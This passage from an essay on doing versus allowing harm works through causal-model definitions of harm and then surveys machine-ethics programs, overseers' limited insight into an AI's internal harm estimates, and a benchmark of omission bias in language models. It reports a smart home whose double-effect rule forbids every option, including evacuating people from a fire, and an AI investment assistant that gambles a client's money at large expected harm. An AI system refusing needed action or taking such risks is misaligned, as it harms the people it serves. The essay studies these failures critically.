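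To find the direct harm in the backup poisoner case, we exclude the link from A to B. We suppose the man's drink has no poison, but the backup still responds to Alice's actual behavior and does nothing. The man lives, so the direct harm is 1. The total harm is 0, because the backup would have poisoned him if Alice hadn't.

Richens and colleagues argue that direct harm is not always the right measure to use, and they illustrate this with two stories that fit the same equations. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, who has two. Eve was about to steal both, but she cannot once Bob has noticed Alice's theft. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. In both stories, Bob's utility is 2 in the best outcome, 1 in the middle one and 0 in the worst.

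| | Theft | Shooting | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | keeps $1 | dies painlessly | 1 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve responds | keeps $0 | dies under torture | 0 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve's behavior stays fixed | keeps $2 | lives | 2 |

In both stories the total harm is max{0, 0 − 1} = 0 and the direct harm is max{0, 2 − 1} = 1. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft, because Alice took Bob's money whatever Eve would have done. They use the total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. These verdicts are plausible, but they depend on Alice's reasons, which are not in the equations.

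Beckers and colleagues criticize the method for this kind of freedom. They note that the choice of paths can reproduce the effect of holding variables fixed in cases such as Batman's, but that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths. A modeler can therefore tailor the result. Richens and colleagues defend this choice as they defended the choice of a default action. They argue that the paths are part of the question, and that medical researchers already choose whether to measure a treatment's direct or total effect. As before, this is a good defense of the method as a measuring tool, but it does not help someone who has to apply a constraint.

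The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* leaves less room for choice, but it cannot distinguish the two stories either. If the best outcome is the default, Alice harms Bob in both stories but strictly harms him in neither, because he would have been worse off if she had done nothing. So a constraint against harm forbids both the theft and the shooting, while a constraint against strict harm permits both.

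A rule could fix the paths in advance so that the modeler can't choose them. One candidate would exclude every path that runs through another person's choices. This gives the right result for the backup poisoner, but the wrong one for the blackmailer who threatens Alice until she poisons a man's drink. If we hold Alice's behavior fixed, the man dies with or without the threat, so the rule implies that the blackmailer does him no harm.

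Another rule uses whichever choice of paths gives the greatest harm, with inaction as the default. It correctly counts the backup poisoner, the blackmailer and the drone as harming people. It also clears the officer on the riverbank, since he did nothing and so cannot have done worse than the default. But it still counts neither of the two poisoners as harming anyone, because neither dose affects the other and so there is no path between them to exclude. It also counts every operation as harmful, since we could include the path from the surgeon's knife to the wound and exclude the path to the cure. The natural response is to make an exception for acts that leave the person better off than inaction would have. That exception permits surgery and the shooting, but it must also permit the theft.

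## When does failing to act count as harming?

A man goes on vacation after his neighbor promises to water his flowers. She forgets, and they die. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but nobody would say that the Queen let them die. Physical defaults can't distinguish the two omissions, because they make keeping still the default for everyone. The neighbor, however, made a promise, so several theories let promises and other duties determine which omissions matter. But a duty strong enough to distinguish the neighbor from the Queen may also make the neighbor's forgetting count as doing harm rather than allowing it.

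### The neighbor and the Queen

In Colombo's model of the case, A = 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, B = 1 if the Queen does, and C = 1 if the flowers die. They die only if neither woman waters them, so

C = not-A and not-B,

or in arithmetic, C = (1 − A) × (1 − B). With A = 0 and B = 0, C = 1. Setting A to 1 gives C = 0 × 1 = 0, and setting B to 1 gives C = 1 × 0 = 0. The death therefore depends equally on both omissions.

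Giving omissions a separate name doesn't help. Phil Dowe, who holds that real causes act through physical processes, calls an omission a "quasi-cause" of an outcome if some process caused the outcome and the omitted act would have prevented it by interacting with that process. The flowers died because they dried out, and either woman would have prevented this by watering them, so both omissions are quasi-causes of their death.

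Colombo uses expectations to set the defaults. The neighbor promised to water the flowers, so her default is to water them, while the Queen's default is not to. It is less clear whether the flowers live or die by default. The self-contained test sets one woman's conduct to its default, leaves the other's unchanged, and checks whether the flowers are then also at their default.

| Default for the flowers | Neighbor at her default (A = 1) | Queen at her default (B = 0) |
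|---|---|---|
| they live (C = 0) | C = 0, the default, so she does harm | C = 1, deviant, so she allows harm |
| they die (C = 1) | C = 0, deviant, so she allows harm | C = 1, the default, so she does harm |

Neither row is satisfactory. If the flowers live by default, the neighbor does harm by breaking the promise, just as the neighbor would by pulling them up. If they die by default, the neighbor merely allows their death, but the Queen does harm.

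Colombo avoids both results by using a different default for each question. When we judge the neighbor, the flowers die by default, because flowers die when nobody waters them. When we judge the Queen, they live by default, because the neighbor has agreed to water them. Both women then allow the death, so Colombo adds a rule to exclude the Queen: conduct at its default value is only a background condition.

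The numbers in Colombo's text don't match this explanation. She defines C = 1 as death, but then gives the flowers a default of 0 for the neighbor and 1 for the Queen, describing these as death and survival. Under her definition of C, those values would imply that both women do harm. Reversing the values gives the verdicts she wants.

If we accept the rule about background conditions, we could treat the flowers' death as the default throughout, because the rule excludes the Queen in either row. But this conflicts with Hitchcock's principle of sufficient reason, on which a variable takes its default value when all its direct causes do. With A = 1 and B = 0, C = 0, so the flowers should live by default. It is odd to expect the neighbor to water the flowers and also expect them to die. Once we make these expectations consistent, the neighbor does harm.

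Physical defaults avoid this problem. If the neighbor's default is also not to water the flowers, and the flowers live by default, then C = 1 when either woman is at her default, and both women allow the flowers' death. A constraint against doing harm applies to neither woman, which seems right, but we need a separate rule about promises to explain what the neighbor did wrong.

Another approach is to exclude people like the Queen before asking what caused the death. In a version of the story by the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Billy promises to water Suzy's plant and doesn't, and Vladimir Putin doesn't water it either. One extension of the original Halpern-Pearl definition adds a list of the combinations of values worth considering. If the list leaves out every combination in which Putin waters the plant, Billy's omission is a cause of its death and Putin's isn't. A modeler can defend leaving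 them out by pointing out how absurd it would be for Putin to water the plant, without mentioning duties.

But suppose Suzy's sister Maggie has a key and stops by to check on the house. She could easily have watered the plant, so her failure to do so is also a cause, even though she never promised to. This is a reasonable account of causation, and Suzy might be slightly annoyed with her. However, how realistic it was for each of them to water the plant cannot explain why Billy is more at fault than Maggie.

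### The doctor with the adrenaline

Shelly Kagan considered a more direct use of norms. On this account, conduct that leads to harm counts as doing harm if it violates a norm and as allowing harm if it complies with the norms. The norms could be about what people usually do or what they ought to do.

The account handles some cases that physical defaults get wrong. In Kagan's example, an enemy sneaks into a hospital and removes a comatose patient's respirator. In another version, a doctor switches it off because an ethics committee has decided that she should. Kagan holds that the enemy does harm and the doctor allows it. The account gives the same result because only the enemy violates a norm. Physical defaults classify both as doing harm, because each stops a machine that would otherwise have kept running.

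Other cases count heavily against the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death, as is standard practice in the Gestapo. If the norms are what people around him usually do, the account implies that Franz merely allows the death, because he complies with them. If they are moral norms, it implies that someone who justifiably kills an attacker in self-defense merely allows the attacker to die. Kagan himself thought the account might be too crude.

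Colombo objects that Kagan's account also misclassifies omissions. A bee stings Bob, who goes into anaphylactic shock. A doctor standing nearby has an adrenaline shot that would save him but doesn't give it. She violates a strict professional norm, so on this account she does harm. Colombo finds this untenable, because the sting caused the shock and the doctor only failed to treat it.

However, Colombo's own definitions give the same result if duties set the defaults. The doctor's case has the same equation as the bodyguard's, and the bodyguard did harm once her job made giving the antidote the default. If the doctor's default is to inject Bob, and Bob lives by default, she does harm too. Colombo's objection to Kagan therefore also applies to her own proposal. With the physical default, the doctor allows the death.

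Colombo could reply that a man in anaphylactic shock dies by default. The doctor would then allow his death even if her default is to treat him. But Colombo accepts that parents who starve their baby do harm, and an unfed baby dies just as naturally as an untreated man in shock. To get all of Colombo's verdicts, we have to choose different defaults for the victims in cases with the same structure.

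| Omission | Agent's default | Victim's default needed | Colombo's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor doesn't water the flowers | waters them | they die | allows harm |
| Doctor doesn't inject Bob | injects him | he dies | allows harm |
| Parents don't feed their baby | feed the baby | the baby lives | do harm |

Colombo suggests that the more important a norm seems, the more readily people treat its violation as a complete explanation of the harm. That might explain the difference between the baby and the flowers. It is less convincing for the doctor, whose duty to save Bob is also important, and it gives no threshold at which allowing becomes doing. It is more natural to say that the parents let their baby die than that they killed it, however severely we condemn them.

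Experiments suggest that people mix the two judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that moral appraisal affects whether people classify conduct as doing or allowing. David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about end-of-life cases in 2020. These findings support Colombo's view of how people use the words, but they don't show that we should use them the same way in a constraint.

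### Golf clubs and tips

Defining harm involves a similar choice about which expectations to include. Beckers and colleagues compare two stories. In the first, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In the second, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. Let G = 1 if Batman hands over the clubs or money, and O = 1 if the other person receives them. In both stories, the equation is O = G, and both variables are 0.

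Suppose the other person's utility is 1 with the gift and 0 without it. In each story, Batman's omission causes a worse outcome than handing over the gift would have. Whether it also harms the other person depends on the default utility d, the level below which an outcome can count as a harm.

| Who goes without | Default utility (d) | Is 0 below d? | Harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, who had no reason to expect clubs | 0 | no | no |
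| Robin, a caddy who has received clubs every season | 1 | yes | yes |
| A waiter in the United States | 1 | yes | yes |
| A waiter where nobody expects tips | 0 | no | no |

These verdicts are plausible, but one relies on what someone is entitled to and the other on what someone is likely to get. Beckers and colleagues say that nothing suggests Robin is entitled to golf clubs, but point out that American waiters nearly always get tips. Suppose a farm owner has never paid his workers the overtime they have earned. He harms them by withholding it again if the default is what he owes them, but not if the default is what they usually receive. It is clearly better to say that he harms them, but then the definition of harm depends on a duty.

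Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. In their version of the story, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. She has no obligation to give them to him, so her default is to keep them and the harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, her default is to hand them over, so withholding them harms him by max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

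The two approaches disagree when a third person is involved. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing of this and owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she doesn't and he has no clubs, and 1 if she doesn't and he has the clubs. Eve harmed Bob only if the default utility is above 0. But with any such default, Alice harmed him too, because he would have been better off with the clubs.

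Default actions give a better answer. Alice's default is to keep her clubs, so she does not harm Bob. Eve's default is not to rob him, so she harms him by max{0, 0.5 − 0} = 0.5. The approach works because each person can have her own default action, while Bob's default utility is the same whoever we are judging.

It also distinguishes the neighbor from the Queen. Suppose the owner's utility is 1 if his flowers live and 0 if they die. The neighbor's default is to water them, so she does him a harm of 1 by not watering them. The Queen's default is not to water them, so she does him no harm.

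But a vandal who pulled up the flowers would also do the owner a harm of max{0, 1 − 0} = 1. Treating the two harms as equal works if we only want to measure how much worse off the owner is than he should have been. It doesn't work for a constraint against doing harm, because pulling up someone's flowers is supposed to be harder to justify than failing to water them. If inaction is the default instead, the vandal still does a harm of 1 and the neighbor does none.

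### The poisoner who could still warn her victim

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, discusses agents who had a part in starting the danger, unlike those in the cases so far. In one case, from Jason Hanna, an agent poisons a teapot in the morning. A man will drink from it in the afternoon and die unless she warns him, and she doesn't. By not warning him, she allows what she did in the morning to become a killing, but she doesn't commit a second one. Hanna calls this letting oneself do harm.

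The equation is the same as for Alice and the bodyguard, but one person now plays both roles. With physical defaults, she counts as doing harm in the morning and allowing it in the afternoon.

Hanna uses two further cases to show why neither label fits the afternoon well. In the first, the poisoner can either warn the man or save two drowning strangers. It seems she must warn the man, although someone who had not poisoned him should save the two. In the second, two people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. It seems she must not do this, even though she will then have killed two people instead of one.

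| Default for warning | What failing to warn is | May she save the two swimmers instead? | May she run over one person to warn two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| she stays silent | allowing harm | yes | no |
| she gives the warning | doing harm | no | the constraint forbids both options |

Each row gives the intuitive answer in only one case. In the first row, the constraint doesn't require her to warn the man, so she may save the larger number. In the second, she does harm whether or not she runs over the stranger, and if we break the tie by counting victims, she should run him over. Hanna argued that this difficulty is general (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*), because explanations of why letting oneself do harm is worse than ordinary allowing tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and explanations of why it is less bad than doing harm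 tend to imply that it is no worse than ordinary allowing.

Unruh classifies failing to warn as an unusual form of allowing harm and adds a special obligation toward people whom one has wronged or will wrong. This obligation explains why the agent must warn the man before she saves strangers. Because failing to warn is still allowing harm, she may not kill anyone to warn him.

Ingmar Persson finds something self-indulgent in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about other people's. Unruh's solution is less open to this complaint, because the agent owes the warning to the man she poisoned. But the obligation to warn him may need a broader basis than past wrongdoing. If the agent had put the poison in the teapot only because it was the safest place to hide it from a murderer, Unruh thinks our intuitions would be the same, even though the agent may not have wronged anyone by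 creating the danger.

Hanna describes a harder case, in which the agent has already tried to put things right. Last week the agent set off something that is about to kill five people. She has just pressed a button that starts a reaction, which will save the five but kill someone else. If she presses a second button, the reaction will stop, and the five will die instead of the one. Let B = 1 if she presses the second button, F = 1 if the five die, and K = 1 if the one dies. Then F = B and K = 1 − B. With the physical default of B = 0, pressing the second button does harm to the five, while not pressing it allows the one to die. A constraint against doing harm therefore forbids pressing the second button.

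Hanna expects defenders of the doctrine to say that the agent must press it, since it would be odd to forbid her to start the reaction but permit her to let it continue. Unruh replies that the five are no longer in danger and that it may be wrong to endanger them again. The self-contained test supports Unruh's reply only if the model leaves out the reaction. Suppose we add a variable R, which is 1 if the reaction continues and 0 by default, with the equations R = 1 − B, F = 1 − R and K = R. When B = 0, R takes the deviant value 1, so neither network is self-contained. In this model, the agent allows harm whichever option she chooses, and the constraint doesn't settle what she should do.

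Unruh thinks that letting oneself do harm is common outside philosophical examples. Decisions about climate change, for instance, are partly about whether to prevent harm from one's own past emissions. A rule that covered only new acts would leave out much of what people think polluters owe.

### Can duties define doing harm and still explain why it is wrong?

A constraint against doing harm is supposed to help explain why Alice may not poison the drink. If poisoning it counts as doing harm only because it violates a duty not to poison people, the explanation is circular. Colombo makes a similar complaint about theories that define doing as the violation of a right against interference. We already knew that violating such a right was especially serious, so calling it "doing harm" only renames it. Physical defaults avoid this circularity because they don't depend on duties.

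The neighbor's case isn't circular in the same way, because her duty comes from her promise and not from the constraint. But treating her omission as doing harm counts the promise twice. Suppose she finds an injured stranger on the way to the flowers and has to drive him to the hospital. The promise is a fairly weak reason to water the flowers, and almost anyone would say she may break it. If breaking it were also doing harm, she would need a stronger justification, although nothing about the promise or the flowers had changed.

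One reply is to let social facts set the defaults without deciding which of them create duties, but this still requires a moral judgment about which facts count. A model can record that someone made a promise or took a job, just as it can record who owns a respirator. But suppose a contract killer promises to shoot someone. Let A = 1 if he shoots and D = 1 if the victim dies, so that D = A. If his promise makes A = 1 the default, then D = 1 when A takes its default value. Since the victim lives by default, D = 1 is deviant, so on this account the killer merely allows the death. To avoid this absurd result, we have to make the moral judgment that a promise to commit murder doesn't set the default.

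Colombo accepts that moral expectations help set the defaults. She thinks that judgments of "doing" and "allowing" combine how someone's conduct led to a harm with what we think that person should have done. When people disagree about whether something was doing harm, she recommends discussing the underlying norms instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her later work (2024) treats the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for finding cases where people are especially responsible for harm, but a less reliable one when cases are unusual or lack detail.

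This view may well be right about ordinary moral talk, and it explains why the distinction can matter even if it isn't fundamental. But it makes a constraint largely redundant, because if we have to settle the relevant duties before we can classify an omission, we could apply those duties directly.

A better solution is to define doing harm with physical defaults and give duties to prevent harm their own rules, as Unruh does for the poisoner. Such rules can use the same causal model. One could forbid the neighbor to break her promise when the flowers' survival depends on her keeping it. The Queen made no promise, so that rule doesn't apply to her. Another could make the parents' duty to feed their baby almost impossible to override, while still not classifying the starvation as something they did. Separate rules don't help much with the man who stays sitting on someone's chest until she suffocates.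 We can give him a duty to get up, but many people will think he killed her, and that a rule about failing to help misdescribes what he did.

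## How have machines been given rules against doing harm?

A program that predicts the effects of its actions already has much of what it needs to apply a constraint. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical reasoning into computers, have written such programs, usually for small, handmade models. Most of these programs use but-for dependence or something close to it, so they have its faults. They also show how easily a reasonable-looking model can produce an absurd verdict.

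### Ranking and forbidding with one model

The HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) project produced a software library that robots can use to assess their options. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) represents moral situations with "causal agency models", which are structural causal models in which every variable is true or false. Each model lists the agent's possible actions, the background conditions and the consequences, with an equation for each consequence. For some rules, the model also includes utilities and a record of which consequences the agent intends.

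The program ranks the options by making each action true in turn, computing the consequences and adding up their utilities. To apply a constraint, it intervenes on variables in the same equations to determine what caused what.

One of HERA's constraints is the principle of double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, this principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect of something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. It therefore distinguishes among the harms that people do, and does not separate doing harm from allowing it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give a version based on HERA, under which an action must meet five conditions:

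1. The action itself has a utility of at least 0.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No consequence with a negative utility is a cause of one with a positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that come about add up to more than 0.

"Cause" here means but-for cause. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, which uses the same test in HERA, states that the test cannot handle preemption.

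### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's example comes from Juno, their group's new version of HERA. A smart home controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. There is a fire at night. Let T = 1 if the system turns on the lights and E = 1 if it attempts an evacuation. Let L = 1 if the lights are on, S = 1 if people can see, O = 1 if they get out, and K = 1 if they are safe. With no daylight and a dangerous fire, the equations are

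L = T, S = L, O = E × S, and K = O.

Safety has a utility of 10. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity.

| Option | Lights on (L) | People get out (O) | People are safe (K) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Doing both ranks highest by total utility, but the double-effect rule forbids it. If we set L to 0, people can't see, so nobody gets out and K = 0. The lights being on is therefore a cause of people's safety, and it has negative utility, which violates the fourth condition. The other three options fail the fifth condition, so the rule permits none of the four.

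The fourth condition depends only on whether the numbers are positive or negative. The house would not evacuate people even if the electricity counted as minus a thousandth of a unit and their safety as plus a million. During the day, it could evacuate them without the lights, so this obstacle would disappear.

Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully understood the rule when they wrote the model. They attribute the failure to the fourth condition, but the simplified model they publish also fails the second, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence. It fails the third as well, unless getting out has value of its own or the model lists safety as a goal of the evacuation.

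They now favor treating electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on. A new variable W, with W = L, is 1 if the house uses extra power, and the utility of −1 moves from L to W. Setting W to 0 and changing nothing else still gives K = 1, so the extra power use is now a side effect rather than a means. If safety is also listed as a goal, doing both passes all five conditions, with the same total of 9.

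This repairs the example, but the rule has a deeper fault because it treats every drawback as a harm to someone. The principle of double effect is about serious harms, and nobody is wronged when a house uses electricity to save the people inside. The Kantian models in HERA avoid this mistake by specifying whom each consequence affects. A person is treated as a means if something the action causes both affects her and helps to cause a goal. She is treated as an end if some goal benefits her and none harms her. An action is permissible if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end. This rule permits turning on the lights, which treats nobody as a means, and amputating a man's leg to save his life.

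Developers sometimes suggest that the people affected by a system should approve its values and rules. Dennis and Fisher recommend also checking what the system does in particular scenarios, because many people could have approved this model without noticing the problem. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would evacuate people from a fire whatever the time of day and whatever else was going on.

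### From single acts to plans

A robot usually has to choose a series of actions, and judging each one separately can be misleading. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend rules like HERA's to whole plans. Their models contain facts, actions that change the facts, and events that happen at set times unless something stops them. Each fact has a utility, and the value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold at the end. Two of their rules concern harm:

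- **Do no harm.** For every bad fact that holds at the end of the plan, the fact must still hold at the end whichever of the plan's actions we delete.
- **Do no instrumental harm.** No bad fact that holds at the end may be a means to the goal. A fact is a means if there are some actions from which we could delete that effect, leaving their other effects in place, so that the plan no longer achieved the goal.

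When a deletion makes a later action impossible, the test skips that action and continues.

The first rule forbids Alice's plan but permits the bodyguard's. Alice's plan has one action, and deleting it saves the man. The bodyguard's plan is empty, so there is nothing to delete. Lindner and colleagues have in effect made inaction the baseline.

Testing every combination of actions makes the rule stricter than comparing only with doing nothing. Suppose a doctor finds a man dying of poison, gives him an antidote, and then poisons him again.

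| Actions left in the plan | Result |
|---|---|
| antidote, then poison | he dies |
| antidote only | he lives |
| poison only | he dies |
| neither | he dies |

The man would also have died if the doctor had done nothing, so he is not harmed according to a measure based only on that comparison. The do-no-harm rule forbids the plan because of the second row, and it is clearly right to forbid it. However, the rule also forbids a firefighter from setting up his own net for one man and then moving it to catch five other people. McMahan thought this firefighter merely let the first man die.

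The test also handles some cases of overdetermination. If Alice puts two lethal doses in the drink, deleting either one makes no difference, but deleting both saves the man, so the rule forbids her plan. The test does not help when two people each add a lethal dose, because it never deletes the other person's dose, which is not part of Alice's plan.

#### The trolley and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues test their rules on two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track, which will kill him.

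Each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1. Pulling the lever gives 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. Pushing the man also gives 4, and not pushing him gives −4, so ranking by utility favors acting in both cases. The do-no-harm rule forbids both actions because, in each case, deleting the action would save the man who dies.

The rule against instrumental harm distinguishes pulling the lever from pushing the big man. If we delete the death on the side track but leave the lever pulled, the five still live, so the death is not a means of saving them. If we delete the effect that leaves the big man dead on the track, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five. His death is therefore a means of saving them, and the rule forbids pushing him.

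That verdict relies on treating "dead on the track" as a single fact. If a modeler instead uses one fact for the man's body being on the track and another for his being dead, deleting only his death leaves his body there to stop the trolley. His death is then no longer a means, so the rule permits the push. The smart home example was fixed in the same way, by separating the cost from the light, which turned a means into a side effect. The rule treats both cases the same, although the separation is reasonable for electricity and outrageous for the man on the bridge. Philosophers have long discussed this as the problem of closeness.

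#### How hard the rules are to check

The double-effect rule for plans adds the requirements that no action is bad in itself and that the goal and the total utility meet certain conditions. Lindner and colleagues also formalize a rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may neither cause harm nor fail to prevent it. That rule forbids every option in both trolley cases, including doing nothing.

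| Rule | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | permits | forbids | polynomial time |
| Highest total utility | permits | permits | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | forbids | forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permits | forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permits | forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | forbids | forbids | PSPACE-complete |

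The first rule is easy to check because the program only has to look up each action's utility. One set of deletions that avoids a harm is enough to show that a plan violates the do-no-harm rule, but showing that the plan complies may require checking every set. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are probably harder still, because the program has to consider every other plan the agent could have followed. In theory, then, checking the constraint against doing harm is easier than ranking plans by their consequences, even though constraints are often thought of as an extra burden on top of predicting consequences.

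For *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) wrote a program that searches for plans that satisfy the do-no-harm rule. It gives a partial plan a penalty for each avoidable harm, so that it explores less harmful plans sooner. It can't discard a harmful partial plan, because a later action might undo the harm and the rule applies only to the final outcome. When the program reaches the goal, it tests all the deletions and rejects the plan if any harm was avoidable, whatever the plan's benefits.

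### A ban or a price

Richens and colleagues use a penalty in the decision itself. An agent with harm aversion λ maximizes

V = U − λh,

where U is utility and h is harm compared with a default action. When λ = 0, the agent just maximizes utility. In general, it accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit.

To compare this with a ban, suppose Alice can stop n other poisoners, each about to kill one person, by poisoning one innocent man. Each survivor counts as 1 and each death as 0, and Alice's default is to do nothing. The measure covers one person at a time, so we sum the harm across people. If she does nothing, only the innocent man lives, so U = 1, h = 0 and V = 1. If she poisons him, only the n others live, so U = n, h = 1 and V = n − λ.

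| Lives saved (n) | V of doing nothing | V of poisoning, λ = 0 | V of poisoning, λ = 3 | V of poisoning, λ = 10 | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −8 | forbids |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | −5 | forbids |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 10 | forbids |

Alice poisons the man whenever n, the number of people this saves, is greater than 1 + λ. With λ = 3, she refuses to kill him to save two people but kills him to save five. Under a strict ban, she refuses for any n.

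The penalty still does more than rank killings as especially bad. The deaths that the other poisoners cause do not count as harm by Alice, since those people would also have died if she had done nothing. She therefore has a special reason not to kill, even to prevent more killings, although saving enough lives can outweigh that reason. This fits the view that constraints give way in a catastrophe, but not the view that killing an innocent person is wrong however many it would save.

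A modest value of λ can also permit a surprising amount of expected harm. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return to $2,000, but there is about a one-in-six chance that the return is negative, and then the loss is 20 times as large. The expected harm, compared with a default of leaving the investment alone, is about $158. With λ = 10, the assistant values the gamble at 2,000 − 1,580 = $420 and the trade at only $110, so it gambles. It prefers the trade only once λ reaches about 12.

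Bans have trouble with risk too, because a practical ban needs a threshold for how much risk to allow. Suppose it permits any action with at most a 1% chance of killing someone. A machine that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% risk, has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person without breaking the rule. A designer could apply the threshold to the whole plan instead, but would then have to decide how long a plan is. A penalty avoids this problem because expected harms add up across actions.

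### The cost of computing causes

Neither HERA nor the do-no-harm rule for plans identifies Alice as the killer when a backup poisoner is ready. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition does, but it requires more computation. To check a candidate cause, a program must find variables to hold fixed and an alternative value that changes the outcome, and show that no smaller cause exists. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that this puts the problem in the complexity class D₁ᴾ, which covers questions that require both a successful search and a proof that another search must fail. The original definition puts it in a class that computer scientists believe is harder.

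Applying a constraint may require finding all the causes of a harm, not just one. An act that is not a cause by itself may still be part of one, like each of the two poisoners' doses. Earlier programs either stopped at one cause or could not guarantee that they had found them all. In November 2026, Woydt and colleagues published the first method that provably finds every actual cause and nothing else.

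Their method works backward from the outcome. In the backup case, B = not-A and D = A or B, with actual values A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. Given the equation for D, the man would have lived only if A and B were both 0. The program then looks for interventions that produce those values. Setting A to 0 is not enough by itself, because the equation for B then makes B = 1, but setting A to 0 while holding B at its actual value of 0 works, so Alice's act is a cause. The program repeats this for other sets of variables further back in the model, then discards any cause that contains a smaller one. Because it starts from the values that would have prevented the outcome, it doesn't have to try every alternative value of every variable.

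The number of checks still grows quickly, up to 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables upstream of the outcome, because each can be part of the candidate cause, held fixed, or left alone. Memory is a tighter limit. Woydt and colleagues ran the program on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, and it finished all 390 random models with 3 to 15 true-or-false variables. With 16 variables, it ran out of memory. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so a computer with twice the memory could handle roughly one more.

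That is enough for any of the poisonings here, but not for a car in traffic. A robot could save work by checking only the few actions it is considering instead of finding every cause, or it could use a faster method that might miss some causes.

### Whose model does the machine use?

All these programs take the causal model as given. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, raises the concern that in HERA a human has to build the model in advance, and the agent cannot revise it for new information or a new environment. A constraint may therefore miss harms that the modeler did not foresee. For example, if the model leaves out a cook who keeps vinegar next to an unlabeled bottle of poison, the robot may leave the bottle there.

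A machine can instead learn its own model, but then other people need a way to tell what that model implies about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* studies this problem for an AI system that chooses whatever its internal model predicts will be best. An observer sees how often each decision leads to a good outcome and assumes that the system's model gets those rates right. The observer wants to know the "counterfactual harm gap", the probability under the system's model that a decision leads to a bad outcome when the baseline decision would have led to a good one.

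The observed rates give only a range for the harm, as do the survival rates of the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. Let q be the rate of good outcomes under the baseline and p the rate under the decision. By the paper's definition, the harm lies between max{0, q − p} and min{q, 1 − p}. The formula printed in the paper does not match this definition, since it would put the harm at 1 when both decisions always turn out well.

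| Good outcomes under the baseline (q) | Good outcomes under the decision (p) | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row fits both of those treatments. Two medical systems could therefore behave identically even if one's model implied that its treatment harmed nobody and the other's that it killed a fifth of all patients, each of whom would have lived untreated. Behavior is more informative when a decision is clearly worse than the baseline, as in the second row, or never goes wrong, as in the third.

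The paper proves that if the system learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, an observer cannot use its past behavior to rule out any decision. To enforce a limit on expected harm, an overseer would therefore need either some access to the system's model or a separate model for judging its decisions.

### Do language models favor inaction?

Large language models, which many people now ask for moral advice, have no written causal model for a rule to refer to. Researchers can still test whether the language models' answers treat acting and not acting differently. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 218 dilemmas, each in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. Inaction leads to the first outcome in one version and to the second in the other.

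For example, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. If the aim is to end the deer's suffering, a model should answer yes in the first version and no in the second. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and call answering yes both times action bias.

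They tested eight models and then five more, without letting them explain their answers.

| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
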